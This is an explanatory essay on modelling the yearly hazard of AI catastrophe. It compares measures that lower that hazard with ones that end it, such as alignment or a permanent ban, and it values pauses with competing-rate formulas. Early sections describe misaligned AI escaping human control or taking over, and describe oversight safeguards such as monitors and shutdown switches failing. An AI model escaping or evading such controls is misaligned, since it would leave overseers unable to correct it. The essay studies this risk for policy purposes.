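# Lowering the yearly risk of AI catastrophe versus ending it for good

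## What is a hazard rate, and why does a constant one end in near-certain catastrophe?

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Many researchers fear that a misaligned system, one that pursues something else, could escape human control and do irreversible harm if it were far more capable than people. Some of the measures they propose would lower the chance of a catastrophe in any given year, for example by slowing development or testing systems harder before release. Others would end the danger for good, for example through an enforced ban on the most powerful systems. One objection to measures that only lower the yearly chance is that if the same chance recurs every year, a catastrophe becomes nearly certain over enough years.

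Catastrophe here means an existential one, but researchers define that differently. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner include human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Gan's economic model of AI regulation, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), counts any irreversible loss of human control. The probability of losing control should be higher than the probability of extinction, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

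### The survival formula

The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use the same idea when they estimate an eighty-year-old's chance of dying within the year, which is based only on people who lived to eighty.

To last T years, humanity has to get through the first year, with probability 1 − h, then the second, again with probability 1 − h, and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance of survival:

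survival over T years = (1 − h)^T

The cumulative risk, the chance that the catastrophe happens within the period, is one minus this. Many models treat time as continuous and write the chance of avoiding catastrophe as e^(−hT) instead, where e is about 2.718. The two versions give similar results when h is small (36.4% and 36.8% for a hazard of 2% a year over 50 years). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

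| Yearly hazard | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

The table shows the chance of survival. Halving the yearly hazard from 2% to 1% raises the chance of surviving 50 years from 36% to 61%. It also makes surviving 500 years about 160 times as likely, but catastrophe within that period is still all but certain. The time until catastrophe is as likely as not rises from 34 years to 69.

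Any constant hazard above zero eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain, but with a small hazard this takes a very long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes, such as asteroids, threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 500 years is better than 99.9%, although it still falls toward zero over millions of years. In general, catastrophe becomes nearly certain after a few multiples of 1/h years, where h is the yearly hazard. That is a century or two for a hazard of 2%, and millions of years for the natural one.

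The figures of 1% and 2% are illustrations. Nobody has measured the hazard from AI, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People in the field instead offer a "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several similar guesses, including 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. As quoted there, neither estimate specifies a time period, so neither can be converted into a hazard rate. A 20% chance of catastrophe works out to 2.2% a year if it covers ten years, but only 0.45% a year if it covers fifty.

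At least one regulatory proposal puts a number on the hazard rate. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests as an example that each company be limited to less than 1% existential risk per month. Three companies at that limit would together create a risk of about 30% over a year. The group concedes that the threshold is enormously high, and compares it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that the US aviation regulator allows. It considers such a high limit because, in its worked example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of leading to an irreversible AI takeover.

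### The futility argument

With the formula in hand, the case against partial measures is short.

1. Many developers will be able to build powerful AI over many years, and each has some chance of deploying a dangerously misaligned system.
2. Taken together, these chances keep the yearly hazard above some fixed positive level.
3. The hazard never ends.
4. What counts is whether humanity survives in the end, however long it lasts first.
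5. A partial measure lowers the hazard but leaves it above a fixed positive level.
6. So catastrophe is close to certain with the measure or without it, and the measure only moves the date.

The number of developers matters because their hazards add up. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.2% chance a year of releasing the fatal system, for a total of about 2%. If one gives up AI altogether, the total falls to 1.8%, and the point at which catastrophe becomes as likely as not moves from about 35 years away to about 38. The other nine have little reason to follow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories that each gain from arriving early and bear only part of the hazard their speed adds. In that model, when one laboratory holds back, its rivals slow down only partly.

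The hazard could stay high for centuries even if safety methods improve. Cappelen and colleagues give the fullest argument for this, as part of their case that human oversight is unlikely to keep misaligned systems harmless in the long run. Safeguards depend on people and mechanisms that can fail. A supervisor may miss the warning sign, a shutdown switch may fail, or a programmer may make a mistake in the monitoring code. Each leaves some risk, and the risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. Cappelen and colleagues have a few thousand years in mind, and surviving that long requires a very low hazard. A 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years, for example, requires a hazard of about 1 in 28,000 a year. They call this the Perfection Barrier.

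On this view, using AI to improve safety does not remove the difficulty, because danger and safety will not advance at the same pace. Even if safety leads most of the time, there will be periods when a new capability outruns the existing safeguards, and enough of these periods would destroy humanity. Success at safety also creates new danger, because as long as systems remain safe, developers will keep making them more powerful.

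The argument is older than the worry about AI. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman, an engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, described nuclear deterrence as a gamble that states will never fight the nuclear war they always stand ready to fight. Hellman wrote that World War III is inevitable on the current path, and that the only way to avoid extinction is to build a world in which war is unthinkable.

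In *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, published in The Strategist, the political scientist Joseph Nye disputed the coin-tossing picture behind such claims. He allowed that it might fit a purely accidental war, but said such wars are rare. He also argued that human choices can lower the odds, that a limited accident may prompt action that lowers them further, and that conditions are more likely to change over a longer period. These objections don't dispute the multiplication, only the assumption that the yearly risk stays constant for thousands of years. That assumption is no safer for AI, since Cappelen and colleagues themselves think that a serious AI accident could bring about a ban.

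A 2% yearly risk compounds as the table shows only if 2% is the actual hazard, and not an average over "harmless" and "deadly" possibilities. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 4% a year forever and that it is zero, because alignment turns out to be easy for everybody. Their chance of catastrophe in the first year is 2%, the same as in the top row of the table. But their chance of survival is 56% over 50 years, compared with 36% in the table, and 50% over 500 years, compared with 0.004%, because in half of the cases there was never any danger. Much of the disagreement about AI is about this same question of whether alignment is hard at all. Each year without a catastrophe makes the harmless case only slightly more probable, so the question can take a long time to settle. After sixty-six years without a nuclear war between nuclear powers, Hellman still found the yearly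 probability hard to estimate.

Granting that the hazard is real, the argument still rests on three premises:

- **The hazard stays above a fixed positive level.** If a hazard of 2% halved every ten years, humanity would have about a 67% chance of avoiding the catastrophe for ever, because the total hazard would be finite.
- **The hazard never ends.** Even a small yearly chance of a permanent solution changes the sum, because humanity then has to survive only until the solution arrives.
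- **Only ultimate survival counts.** Anyone who also cares about the lives that people lead before the catastrophe has a reason to prefer a later date to an earlier one.

The sections that follow relax these premises one at a time.

### State risk and transition risk

The survival formula fits some dangers better than others. A family in a house with faulty wiring faces a state risk, because each further night there adds to the chance of a fire until somebody replaces the wiring. A patient having an operation faces a transition risk, a one-time danger that depends on the surgeon and the preparation, not on the length of the operation in itself. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where the one-time danger is called step risk.

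AI plausibly poses both state and transition risks. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a deployed model is a state risk because the longer it is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a transition risk. How the danger divides between the two is unknown. The calibration in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits it evenly, which Gan lists as an assumption.

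Repeated transition risks can add up to something that behaves like a state risk. Fifty launches with a 2% risk each leave a 36% chance of survival, the same as fifty years at 2% a year. This is how the futility argument derives a steady hazard from separate decisions by separate developers. The argument assumes that launches continue and that each one adds a new risk. If instead the first superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability in nearly every field) either destroys humanity or protects it against all later ones, there is a single transition risk, r, and the practical question is how far to reduce r before launching that system.

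### What could end the hazard

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy people. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals. A scientific barrier would certainly end the hazard, but nobody can create one. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems, if their argument is right, would probably lower the hazard without ending it. That leaves policy with two ways to try to end the hazard, which are banning the research and ensuring that powerful systems have no reason to destroy people.

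One way to end the hazard is to solve alignment and build protective systems. Aligning a single system is not enough, because another developer can build a misaligned one the following year. The hazard ends only when every later system is also safe, or when defences, perhaps run by aligned AI, can stop the unsafe ones. Gan assumes roughly this sort of exit in a model of competing laboratories. Gan stops counting hazard once AI surpasses the best human experts across the board, reasoning that such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who explains in *AGI Ruin* why he expects AI to be lethal on the current path, does not call alignment impossible. He thinks ordinary science could manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, though he expects humanity to have neither.

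The other way out is an enforced permanent ban. Cappelen and colleagues consider several versions, ranging from a ban on systems more powerful than today's, through one on all machine learning, to one on all artificial computation, and they mention monitoring specialised chips to enforce it. They require the ban to be an equilibrium, meaning an arrangement stable enough to protect humanity for thousands of years, so a ban that lapsed after thirty years would count only as a pause. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and accidents held back nuclear power, but no such case has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

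These four ways of surviving explain why the philosophers who strongly emphasize how small risks accumulate do not conclude that humanity is doomed. They treat the four as successive layers, any one of which would be enough. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the probability is about 66%.

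## Is a temporary reduction worth anything if the hazard never ends?

The futility argument is based only on whether humanity survives in the end. If we also value the lives people lead before the catastrophe, we can ask how much it is worth to lower a hazard that never ends.

One answer comes from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which the philosopher David Thorstad calls the Simple Model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). He uses it to challenge a common claim among longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. The claim is that even a small reduction in existential risk has astronomical value because it protects an enormous number of future lives.

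### What a temporary cut is worth

The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r. (Here r is a risk per century, not the transition risk.) It treats every catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. This fits some AI disasters better than others, since people could lose control to AI and still survive.

By the survival formula, humanity gets through n centuries with probability (1 − r)^n. Each completed century adds v, and the infinite sum comes to

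expected value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like the present one. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and that the risk then goes back to r.

1. Getting through this century is worth v/r. The survivors have had the century itself, worth v, and they face the same prospects as humanity did at the start, worth v(1 − r)/r. The two add up to v/r.
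2. The measure lowers this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r, so it raises the chance of getting through by fr.
3. The measure is therefore worth fr × v/r, which is fv.

The level of risk cancels out. At 20%, halving the risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the survivors get 5v. At 2%, halving it adds 1 point, but the survivors get 50v. The gain in both cases is 0.5v, or half a century's worth of value. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk but protects a proportionally shorter future.

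Halving a risk of 20% may be harder than halving one of 2%, so it could seem fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points. By that measure, a temporary reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%.

| Measure | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk this century | 0.5v | 0.5v |
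| Take one percentage point off this century's risk | 0.05v | 0.5v |
| Remove all risk for ten centuries, after which it returns | 10v | 10v |
| Halve the risk in every century | 5v | 50v |

### Lasting cuts and a growing future

Permanently halving the risk from 20% to 10% raises the value of the future from 4v to 9v, a gain ten times as large as that from halving it for one century. Over unlimited time the cumulative risk is 100% with or without the reduction, so someone who looks only at cumulative risk would miss the whole gain.

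Permanently cutting the risk by a fraction f is worth (v/r) × f/(1 − f). If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of v, while a 90% cut, to 2%, is worth 45v. The value of the future grows without bound as the remaining risk approaches zero. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, Thorstad accepts that ending all existential risk for good would have infinite value in the model, but says he knows of no proposed measure that could do it.

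Ending the hazard from AI would not be enough either, because other hazards would remain. Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, with about 10 percentage points of that from misaligned AI, a figure David Bernard quotes in Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023). If those figures held in every century, which Ord does not claim, the future would be worth 5v. Permanently removing the AI risk would leave a risk of 6.7% per century and raise the value to 14v.

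Background risk of this kind can weaken the case for a policy. Assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme to cut biological risk by 1% would cost between $0.125 and $5 for each year of life saved, on the most favourable of their three models. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) added a total risk of 20% a century, which raised the cost to between $50 and $200. When he also assumed that the programme lowers the risk for only one century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000. By his estimate, the best global health programmes cost about $100 for each year of life saved.

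Assuming that every century has the same value is probably too cautious, since later centuries may have more people living better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth 10v, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v at the higher risk and 49,950v at the lower one. Growth adds most to the value of the cut when the risk is low, because at 20% per century humanity is unlikely to survive to the most valuable centuries.

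Exponential growth could overturn these results. With a risk of 20% a century, the expected value of the future becomes infinite if value grows by 25% a century, which is only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad thinks such growth cannot continue indefinitely. He calculates that income per person would exceed 10^100 dollars if it kept growing at 2.1% a year for 110 centuries.

### Cumulative risk and risk per century

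Some of the largest values claimed for small reductions in risk come from confusing cumulative risk with risk per century. Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, about 10^16 lives in all. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^−8). As Thorstad points out, this calculation works only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years.

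If the risk per century is constant, it must be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Reaching the lower level would therefore take an enormous reduction, even if it looks tiny, and the reduction would have to hold in centuries over which people today have little influence.

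This criticism depends on the risk being constant. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of getting through one dangerous century and, if it does, a 10% chance of lasting a billion years. Raising the chance of getting through that century by just 10^−7 would raise the chance of lasting a billion years by 10^−8. So a temporary reduction can have astronomical value if the risk later falls and stays low.

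### The time of perils

The hypothesis that the risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there is called the time of perils, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. To model it, Thorstad assumes N dangerous centuries with risk r, followed by a lower risk for ever. A cut in this century's risk then has two benefits. One is the extra value during the dangerous period, which is never more than fv. The other is usually far more important:

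f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × value of the safe future

Here fr is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N − 1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. The table gives the total value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
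| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Harris's *Summary* gives the conditions as fewer than 50 dangerous centuries and a later risk below 1% a century. Those limits are loose, since with 20 dangerous centuries the cut is worth only 3v even if the later risk is 0.01% a century. At that later risk, and without any growth in value, the cut is worth more than 100v only if the dangerous period lasts at most four centuries. A risk of 0.01% a century is about one in a million a year, close to the upper limit for natural extinction that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, so nearly all the risk that people create would have to disappear.

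Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

A short time of perils also restores the ordinary view that a bigger danger deserves more attention. If only one century is dangerous, the main benefit of cutting its risk r by a fraction f is fr times the value of the safe future, so doubling the risk doubles the value of a 10% cut. With two dangerous centuries, the benefit rises with the risk until the risk reaches 50% a century.

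### Will the risk fall?

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so by their reasoning the risk should rise. To expect it to fall, they need a reason to think humanity will soon learn to manage these dangers, and he finds the usual reasons weak.

One possibility is that humanity will grow wiser. Sagan and Ord both describe the danger as humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom, but according to Thorstad, neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk by the enormous factor required. More international unity would help, because a country acting only for itself ignores the harm a global catastrophe would do to others. But if a country with 5% of the world's population counted everyone's losses, it would value reducing the risk at most twenty times as much. Governments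 could also give more weight to future generations, for instance through citizens' assemblies, but voters may reject a government that cares much more about the future than they do.

Another hope is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity against an asteroid, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only about one in 10,000. A colony on Mars would give much less protection against a hostile superintelligence or a deliberately spread pathogen. Settlements around distant stars might be safer but are many millennia away. Thorstad finds an economic argument more plausible, that richer societies will spend more on safety, though he doubts it too.

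Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here, that an aligned superintelligence might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every existential risk. He says only that the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. His doubts about wisdom and space travel therefore leave open whether AI itself could bring the risk down.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, divided this argument into 18 premises, including the claims that misaligned AI poses a serious danger now, that an aligned system could also deal with the other existential risks, and that the long future it protected would be good. It considers a low probability reasonable for the whole set, perhaps below 1%, although it doesn't assign a number to each premise. If all 18 were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were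 true would be 1.8%.

That figure is not the probability that the risk will fall. Some of the premises concern ethics, or whether the future will be good for animals, and have no effect on how long humanity survives. Others concern how dangerous AI is now, and if those are false, the risk may already be low. The premises also depend on one another, so multiplying them as if they were independent can make the figure too low. The analysis does show that establishing astronomical value takes many more assumptions than establishing that the hazard will end.

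### Replies to Thorstad

History gives some reason to doubt that high risk will last. At 20% a century, humanity's chance of surviving its first 300,000 years would have been effectively zero, so if the risk is that high today, it must have risen recently. It could now stay high or fall again. Neither possibility is much more likely than the other at the outset, because both include the surprising recent rise.

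The time of perils hypothesis requires the risk to fall soon, fall very far, and not rise again. The risk could instead go up and down as new technologies arrive. Past rates alone can't show which will happen, because that depends on what future technologies do.

Uncertainty about the risk also makes long survival more likely, as in the earlier example of a hazard that is either 4% or zero. If people are still here in 5,000 years, the risk was probably lower than the pessimists feared. So if humanity reaches a distant century, the risk then should be lower on average than the risk today.

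This makes the future more valuable, but it does not necessarily make a temporary cut in risk more valuable. If the risk is constant but nobody knows its level, a cut by the fraction f is still worth fv at every level. The cut is worth much more only if the same possible future has high risk now and low risk later. Combining the high risk from one future with the long survival from another would be a mistake.

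Even a modest chance of such a future greatly raises the value of a temporary reduction, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 20% in every century, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v, compared with 0.1v if the high risk is certain to last. If the chance of a short time of perils is only 1%, the cut is still worth 1.7v. The disagreement is then about how much weight a decision should give to small probabilities of very large benefits.

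*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, offers a subjective guess of 5–10% for the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and treats 0.5% as too low. Its reasons include that superintelligence may be a transition risk rather than a state risk, and that superintelligence may be impossible.

The critique also questions whether a constant risk would be so high. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction a year, which gives humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. In the Simple Model, halving this century's total risk is worth the same at either rate, but reducing it by one percentage point is worth about 1v at a tenth of the Stern rate, compared with 0.1v at the full rate.

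### Years instead of centuries

The century is an awkward unit for AI risk because an AI policy may last only until the next election. A hazard of 2% a year compounds to 87% a century. At that level, the Simple Model gives an expected future of only 15 years, because it counts only centuries that humanity survives to the end. With years as the unit, the same hazard gives an expected future of 49 years.

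In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán makes this change and lets a measure last any number of years. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's. If the risk stayed at 0.22% forever, the same measure would be worth only about 2.5 years. So most of its value in the example comes from the safer period that follows.

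Making a temporary measure last longer adds a lot of value at first, but less later on. If risk and value stay constant over time, a cut that lasts 50 years is worth 47 times as much as one of the same size that lasts a single year. Extending the cut from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by only about half, because humanity has probably died out by then. Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures both cut the risk sharply and last longer than 50 years, and gives the example of a law restricting computing power for AI that a new government repeals after five years. Someone else might also have taken the same step a few years later, in which case the original measure only makes a difference in the years between.

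Another dangerous period could follow the time of perils. Muñoz Morán also models this case, in which the second period might come from another technology or from hostile aliens. If value stays constant over time, adding the second period lowers the worth of a one-year cut in risk by about 18%. Assumptions about growth matter far more. With a single time of perils, the same cut is worth about six million times as much if value grows with the cube of time as if it stays constant. Estimates of astronomical value depend heavily on such guesses about the far future.

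### What this means for people alive now

A benefit of fv can be large, because v is the value of a hundred years of life for everyone on Earth. Muñoz Morán counts one year of the present world as about 8 billion people, each with 0.85 of a year in full health. With a constant population, a century is therefore worth about 680 billion healthy years, and halving the century's risk is worth about 340 billion.

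On the same scale, a reduction can be too small to matter much. Thorstad says that lifting several people out of poverty may be more valuable than reducing this century's risk by one trillionth. On Muñoz Morán's figures, that reduction would be worth about eight months of healthy life for one person.

For people alive today, a temporary reduction can matter a great deal even if the hazard later returns in full. If a policy halved the 2% yearly hazard from the first section for ten years, the chance of catastrophe in that decade would fall from 18.3% to 9.6%. In a world of 8 billion, if the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is about 700 million fewer expected deaths over the decade. A person who would otherwise live another 40 years would gain about two and a half years of life on average, even with the hazard back at 2% after the tenth year.

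None of this requires a time of perils or a view about the value of people not yet born. Thorstad himself says that some measures may be cheap enough for their benefits to people alive today to justify them, and that his arguments count little against these measures.

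## How much does a lower hazard help if the hazard can be ended?

If people could end the hazard for good, by solving alignment or enforcing a lasting ban, humanity would only have to survive until then. A policy that lowers the yearly hazard without ending it can therefore raise the chance of avoiding the catastrophe altogether, because it gives people more time to find a permanent solution.

The benefit of a lower hazard depends on the exit rate, s, which is the chance per year that the hazard ends for good, given that neither the exit nor the catastrophe has happened yet. The examples below use a hazard, h, of 10% a year and an exit rate of 5% a year. These illustrative figures are high enough to make the effects easy to see.

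### Whichever comes first

The situation is like throwing a die repeatedly, where a six means that the hazard has ended, a one or a two means catastrophe, and any other number means another throw. The chance of ending well is one in three, however many throws it takes, because only three numbers stop the throwing and one of them is the six.

The same reasoning works in continuous time:

1. The two rates add up, so the chance that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−(s + h)t). Dolgert (2016), in *Continuous-Time, Discrete-Event Simulation from Counting Processes*, derives this rule for any number of competing events.
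2. The chance that the exit comes in a short interval dt after that is s × e^(−(s + h)t) dt.
3. Adding up all the intervals from now on gives

chance of a safe end = s/(s + h)

With s at 5% and h at 10%, this is 5/15, or 33%. One event or the other happens after 6.7 years on average, and the chance that neither has happened after 30 years is only about 1%. (A rate of 10% a year means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe within a year if the exit doesn't come first, for the reason given in the first section.)

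Actuaries and epidemiologists use models like this for people who can leave a condition in more than one way. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* applies the method to existential risk, using Toby Ord's estimates. Its Markov chain is a set of possible states of the world, with a rate for each move between them.

### Halving h or doubling s

Halving the hazard to 5% raises the chance of a safe end from 33% to 50%. On the die, this is like turning the two into another blank face. Without an exit, the same cut would leave the chance of surviving for ever at zero. (Removing the remaining 5% would add another 50 points, so the second cut of the same size is worth three times as much as the first.)

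Doubling the exit rate to 10% also gives 50%, because only the ratio of s to h matters. Someone who cares only about the final outcome should therefore be indifferent between a policy that halves the hazard and one that doubles the exit rate.

The two policies differ in timing. The average wait until either a catastrophe or the end of the hazard is ten years if the hazard is halved and five if the exit rate is doubled. Halving the hazard therefore gives people more years before a catastrophe if one is coming, while doubling the exit rate brings safety sooner if it is coming.

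Two terms that are equivalent in a formula may also differ greatly in how much they cost to change and how far governments can change them, as Gan's model of competing AI companies shows. The model covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. With three companies racing, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, the same as in the AI Futures Project's example. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. If they all kept the original 5% but slowed to the pace that is best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. These results depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is.

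### A reduction that lasts only ten years

A temporary reduction can also improve the final outcome. Suppose a policy halves the hazard for ten years, after which it returns to 10%.

1. During the ten years, the exit and the catastrophe each have a rate of 5%. The chance that one of them happens is 63%, and it is equally likely to be either, so the chance of a safe end in this period is 31.6%.
2. There is a 37% chance that neither happens. The old odds of one in three then return, which adds another 12.3%.
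3. The total is 44%.

The ten-year policy achieves nearly two-thirds of the gain from a permanent one. Halving the hazard for one year gives 35%, for five years 40%, and for twenty years 48%.

These results depend on how high the two rates are. If both were a tenth as high, the baseline would still be 33%, but halving the hazard for ten years would raise it by only 1.6 points, because neither a solution nor a catastrophe would be likely within the decade. A temporary measure helps most if it covers the years when one or the other is likely.

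*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a similar judgement without a formula. It argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant positive difference, but warns that the trade-offs of particular policies can become unfavourable as people learn more.

### What is a one-year pause worth?

Suppose all the companies stop for a year and the hazard falls to zero. If safety work continues at its full rate, there is a 4.9% chance that the exit comes during the year. In those cases the chance of a safe end goes from 33% to 100%, a gain of 67 points. The pause therefore raises the overall chance of a safe end by 4.9% of 67 points, or 3.3 points.

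If safety work runs at half its usual rate during the pause, the gain is 1.6 points. If safety work stops too, the gain is zero. Everyone still gets an extra year free of this danger, which is worth something in itself, but afterwards they face the same odds as before.

The same method can value any one-year change. Write V for the chance of a safe end without the change, which is 33% here. An exit during the year gains 1 − V, and a catastrophe loses V. If the policy changes the rates to h′ and s′ for the year, the gain is approximately

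s′ × (1 − V) − h′ × V

The table gives the exact results.

| Policy for one year | Hazard | Exit rate | Change in the chance of a safe end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Halve the hazard, keep safety work going | 5% | 5% | +1.6 points |
| Full pause, safety work doubles | 0% | 10% | +6.3 points |
| Full pause, safety work continues | 0% | 5% | +3.3 points |
| Full pause, safety work at half rate | 0% | 2.5% | +1.6 points |
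| Full pause, safety work stops | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Slow everything to half speed | 5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Leaky pause, safety work stops | 4% | 0% | −1.3 points |

Slowing everything to half speed delays the outcome but doesn't change the odds of ending the hazard before a catastrophe, because it halves both the hazard and the exit rate. In general, a temporary policy improves those odds only if the ratio of the exit rate to the hazard is higher while the policy lasts than it would be otherwise.

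The leaky pause does harm. If companies stop building new models but keep the existing ones in use, some danger may remain. If nobody makes progress on safety in the meantime, the pause adds a year of that danger without bringing the end of the hazard any closer.

A longer pause helps more if safety work continues during it. With an exit rate of 5% a year, ten years with no hazard would raise the chance of a safe end from 33% to 60%. Halving the hazard for the same period would raise it to 44%.

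### When safety work lowers the hazard gradually

Safety work may not end the hazard in one stroke. It may instead make each later system somewhat less dangerous. Gan's model of AI regulation works this way, and the value of a month's pause comes out in a similar form:

value of a month = learning × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

Here "learning" is the fraction by which a month of safety work lowers all later hazard. "Hazard still ahead" is the total hazard a company would otherwise face before the dangerous period ends. "Hazard of standing still" is the danger from the current model while everyone waits.

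At the start of the period, the rate of learning is about 0.086 a month, the hazard still ahead is 1.386 (equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe), and pausing adds only about 0.002 of hazard a month. A month's pause therefore lowers the total hazard by about 0.117. If nobody learns anything during that month, the pause instead raises the total by about 0.002.

The next table shows the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, assuming companies then develop AI as they would have without it, but a year later. The second and third rows follow from Gan's formula, and the other figures are Gan's own.

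| Safety work during the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| A pause in which nobody learns anything | 76% |
| Learning at half the usual rate | 57% |
| Learning at the usual rate | 40% |
| Learning at 2.2 times the usual rate | 15% |

The half rate applies if companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power, because companies also learn from studying the models they have already released. The highest rate applies if companies move the computing power they used to develop new models into safety research. Safety research then has eleven times as much computing power, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so learning only a little more than doubles.

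The 40% figure is an input. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the level of risk that the AI Futures Project judged a strict regulatory regime could bring about. The table therefore doesn't show how much a real pause would achieve. But under one set of assumptions, the same twelve months can lower the risk by 60 percentage points or raise it slightly, depending on how companies use them.

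A pause late in the period has less value, because the current model is already dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. In Gan's scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, a pause stops being worthwhile after 14.8 months if all computing power serves customers during it. If the freed computing power goes to safety research, a pause remains worthwhile until 16.7 months.

### Getting safety work done during a pause

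The simplest pause in the AI Futures Project's proposals for the United States would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, since they would not have to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, which the group says regulators would find very difficult. The group sees this pause as a stopgap and would prefer to allow safety research too.

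It suggests solving this by letting companies resume some development while requiring them to reserve a share of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. A company that secretly used this share to improve its products would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. The share might start at 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and rise to 25% if the research proved useful.

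However, publication could make the research worse. Companies may refuse to use their best code and newest methods in experiments they have to publish, and safety results from older methods may not apply to the newest systems. The group would therefore let researchers ask independent auditors for permission to keep some details secret.

The think tank IFP proposes something similar for the automation of AI research. If that automation became dangerous enough to cross a set threshold, companies would have an incentive to move resources into either spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. In the competing-events model, money and talent put into safety raise the exit rate directly, while new applications of existing AI raise it only if they help people solve the problem or defend themselves.

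### If the solution comes in stages

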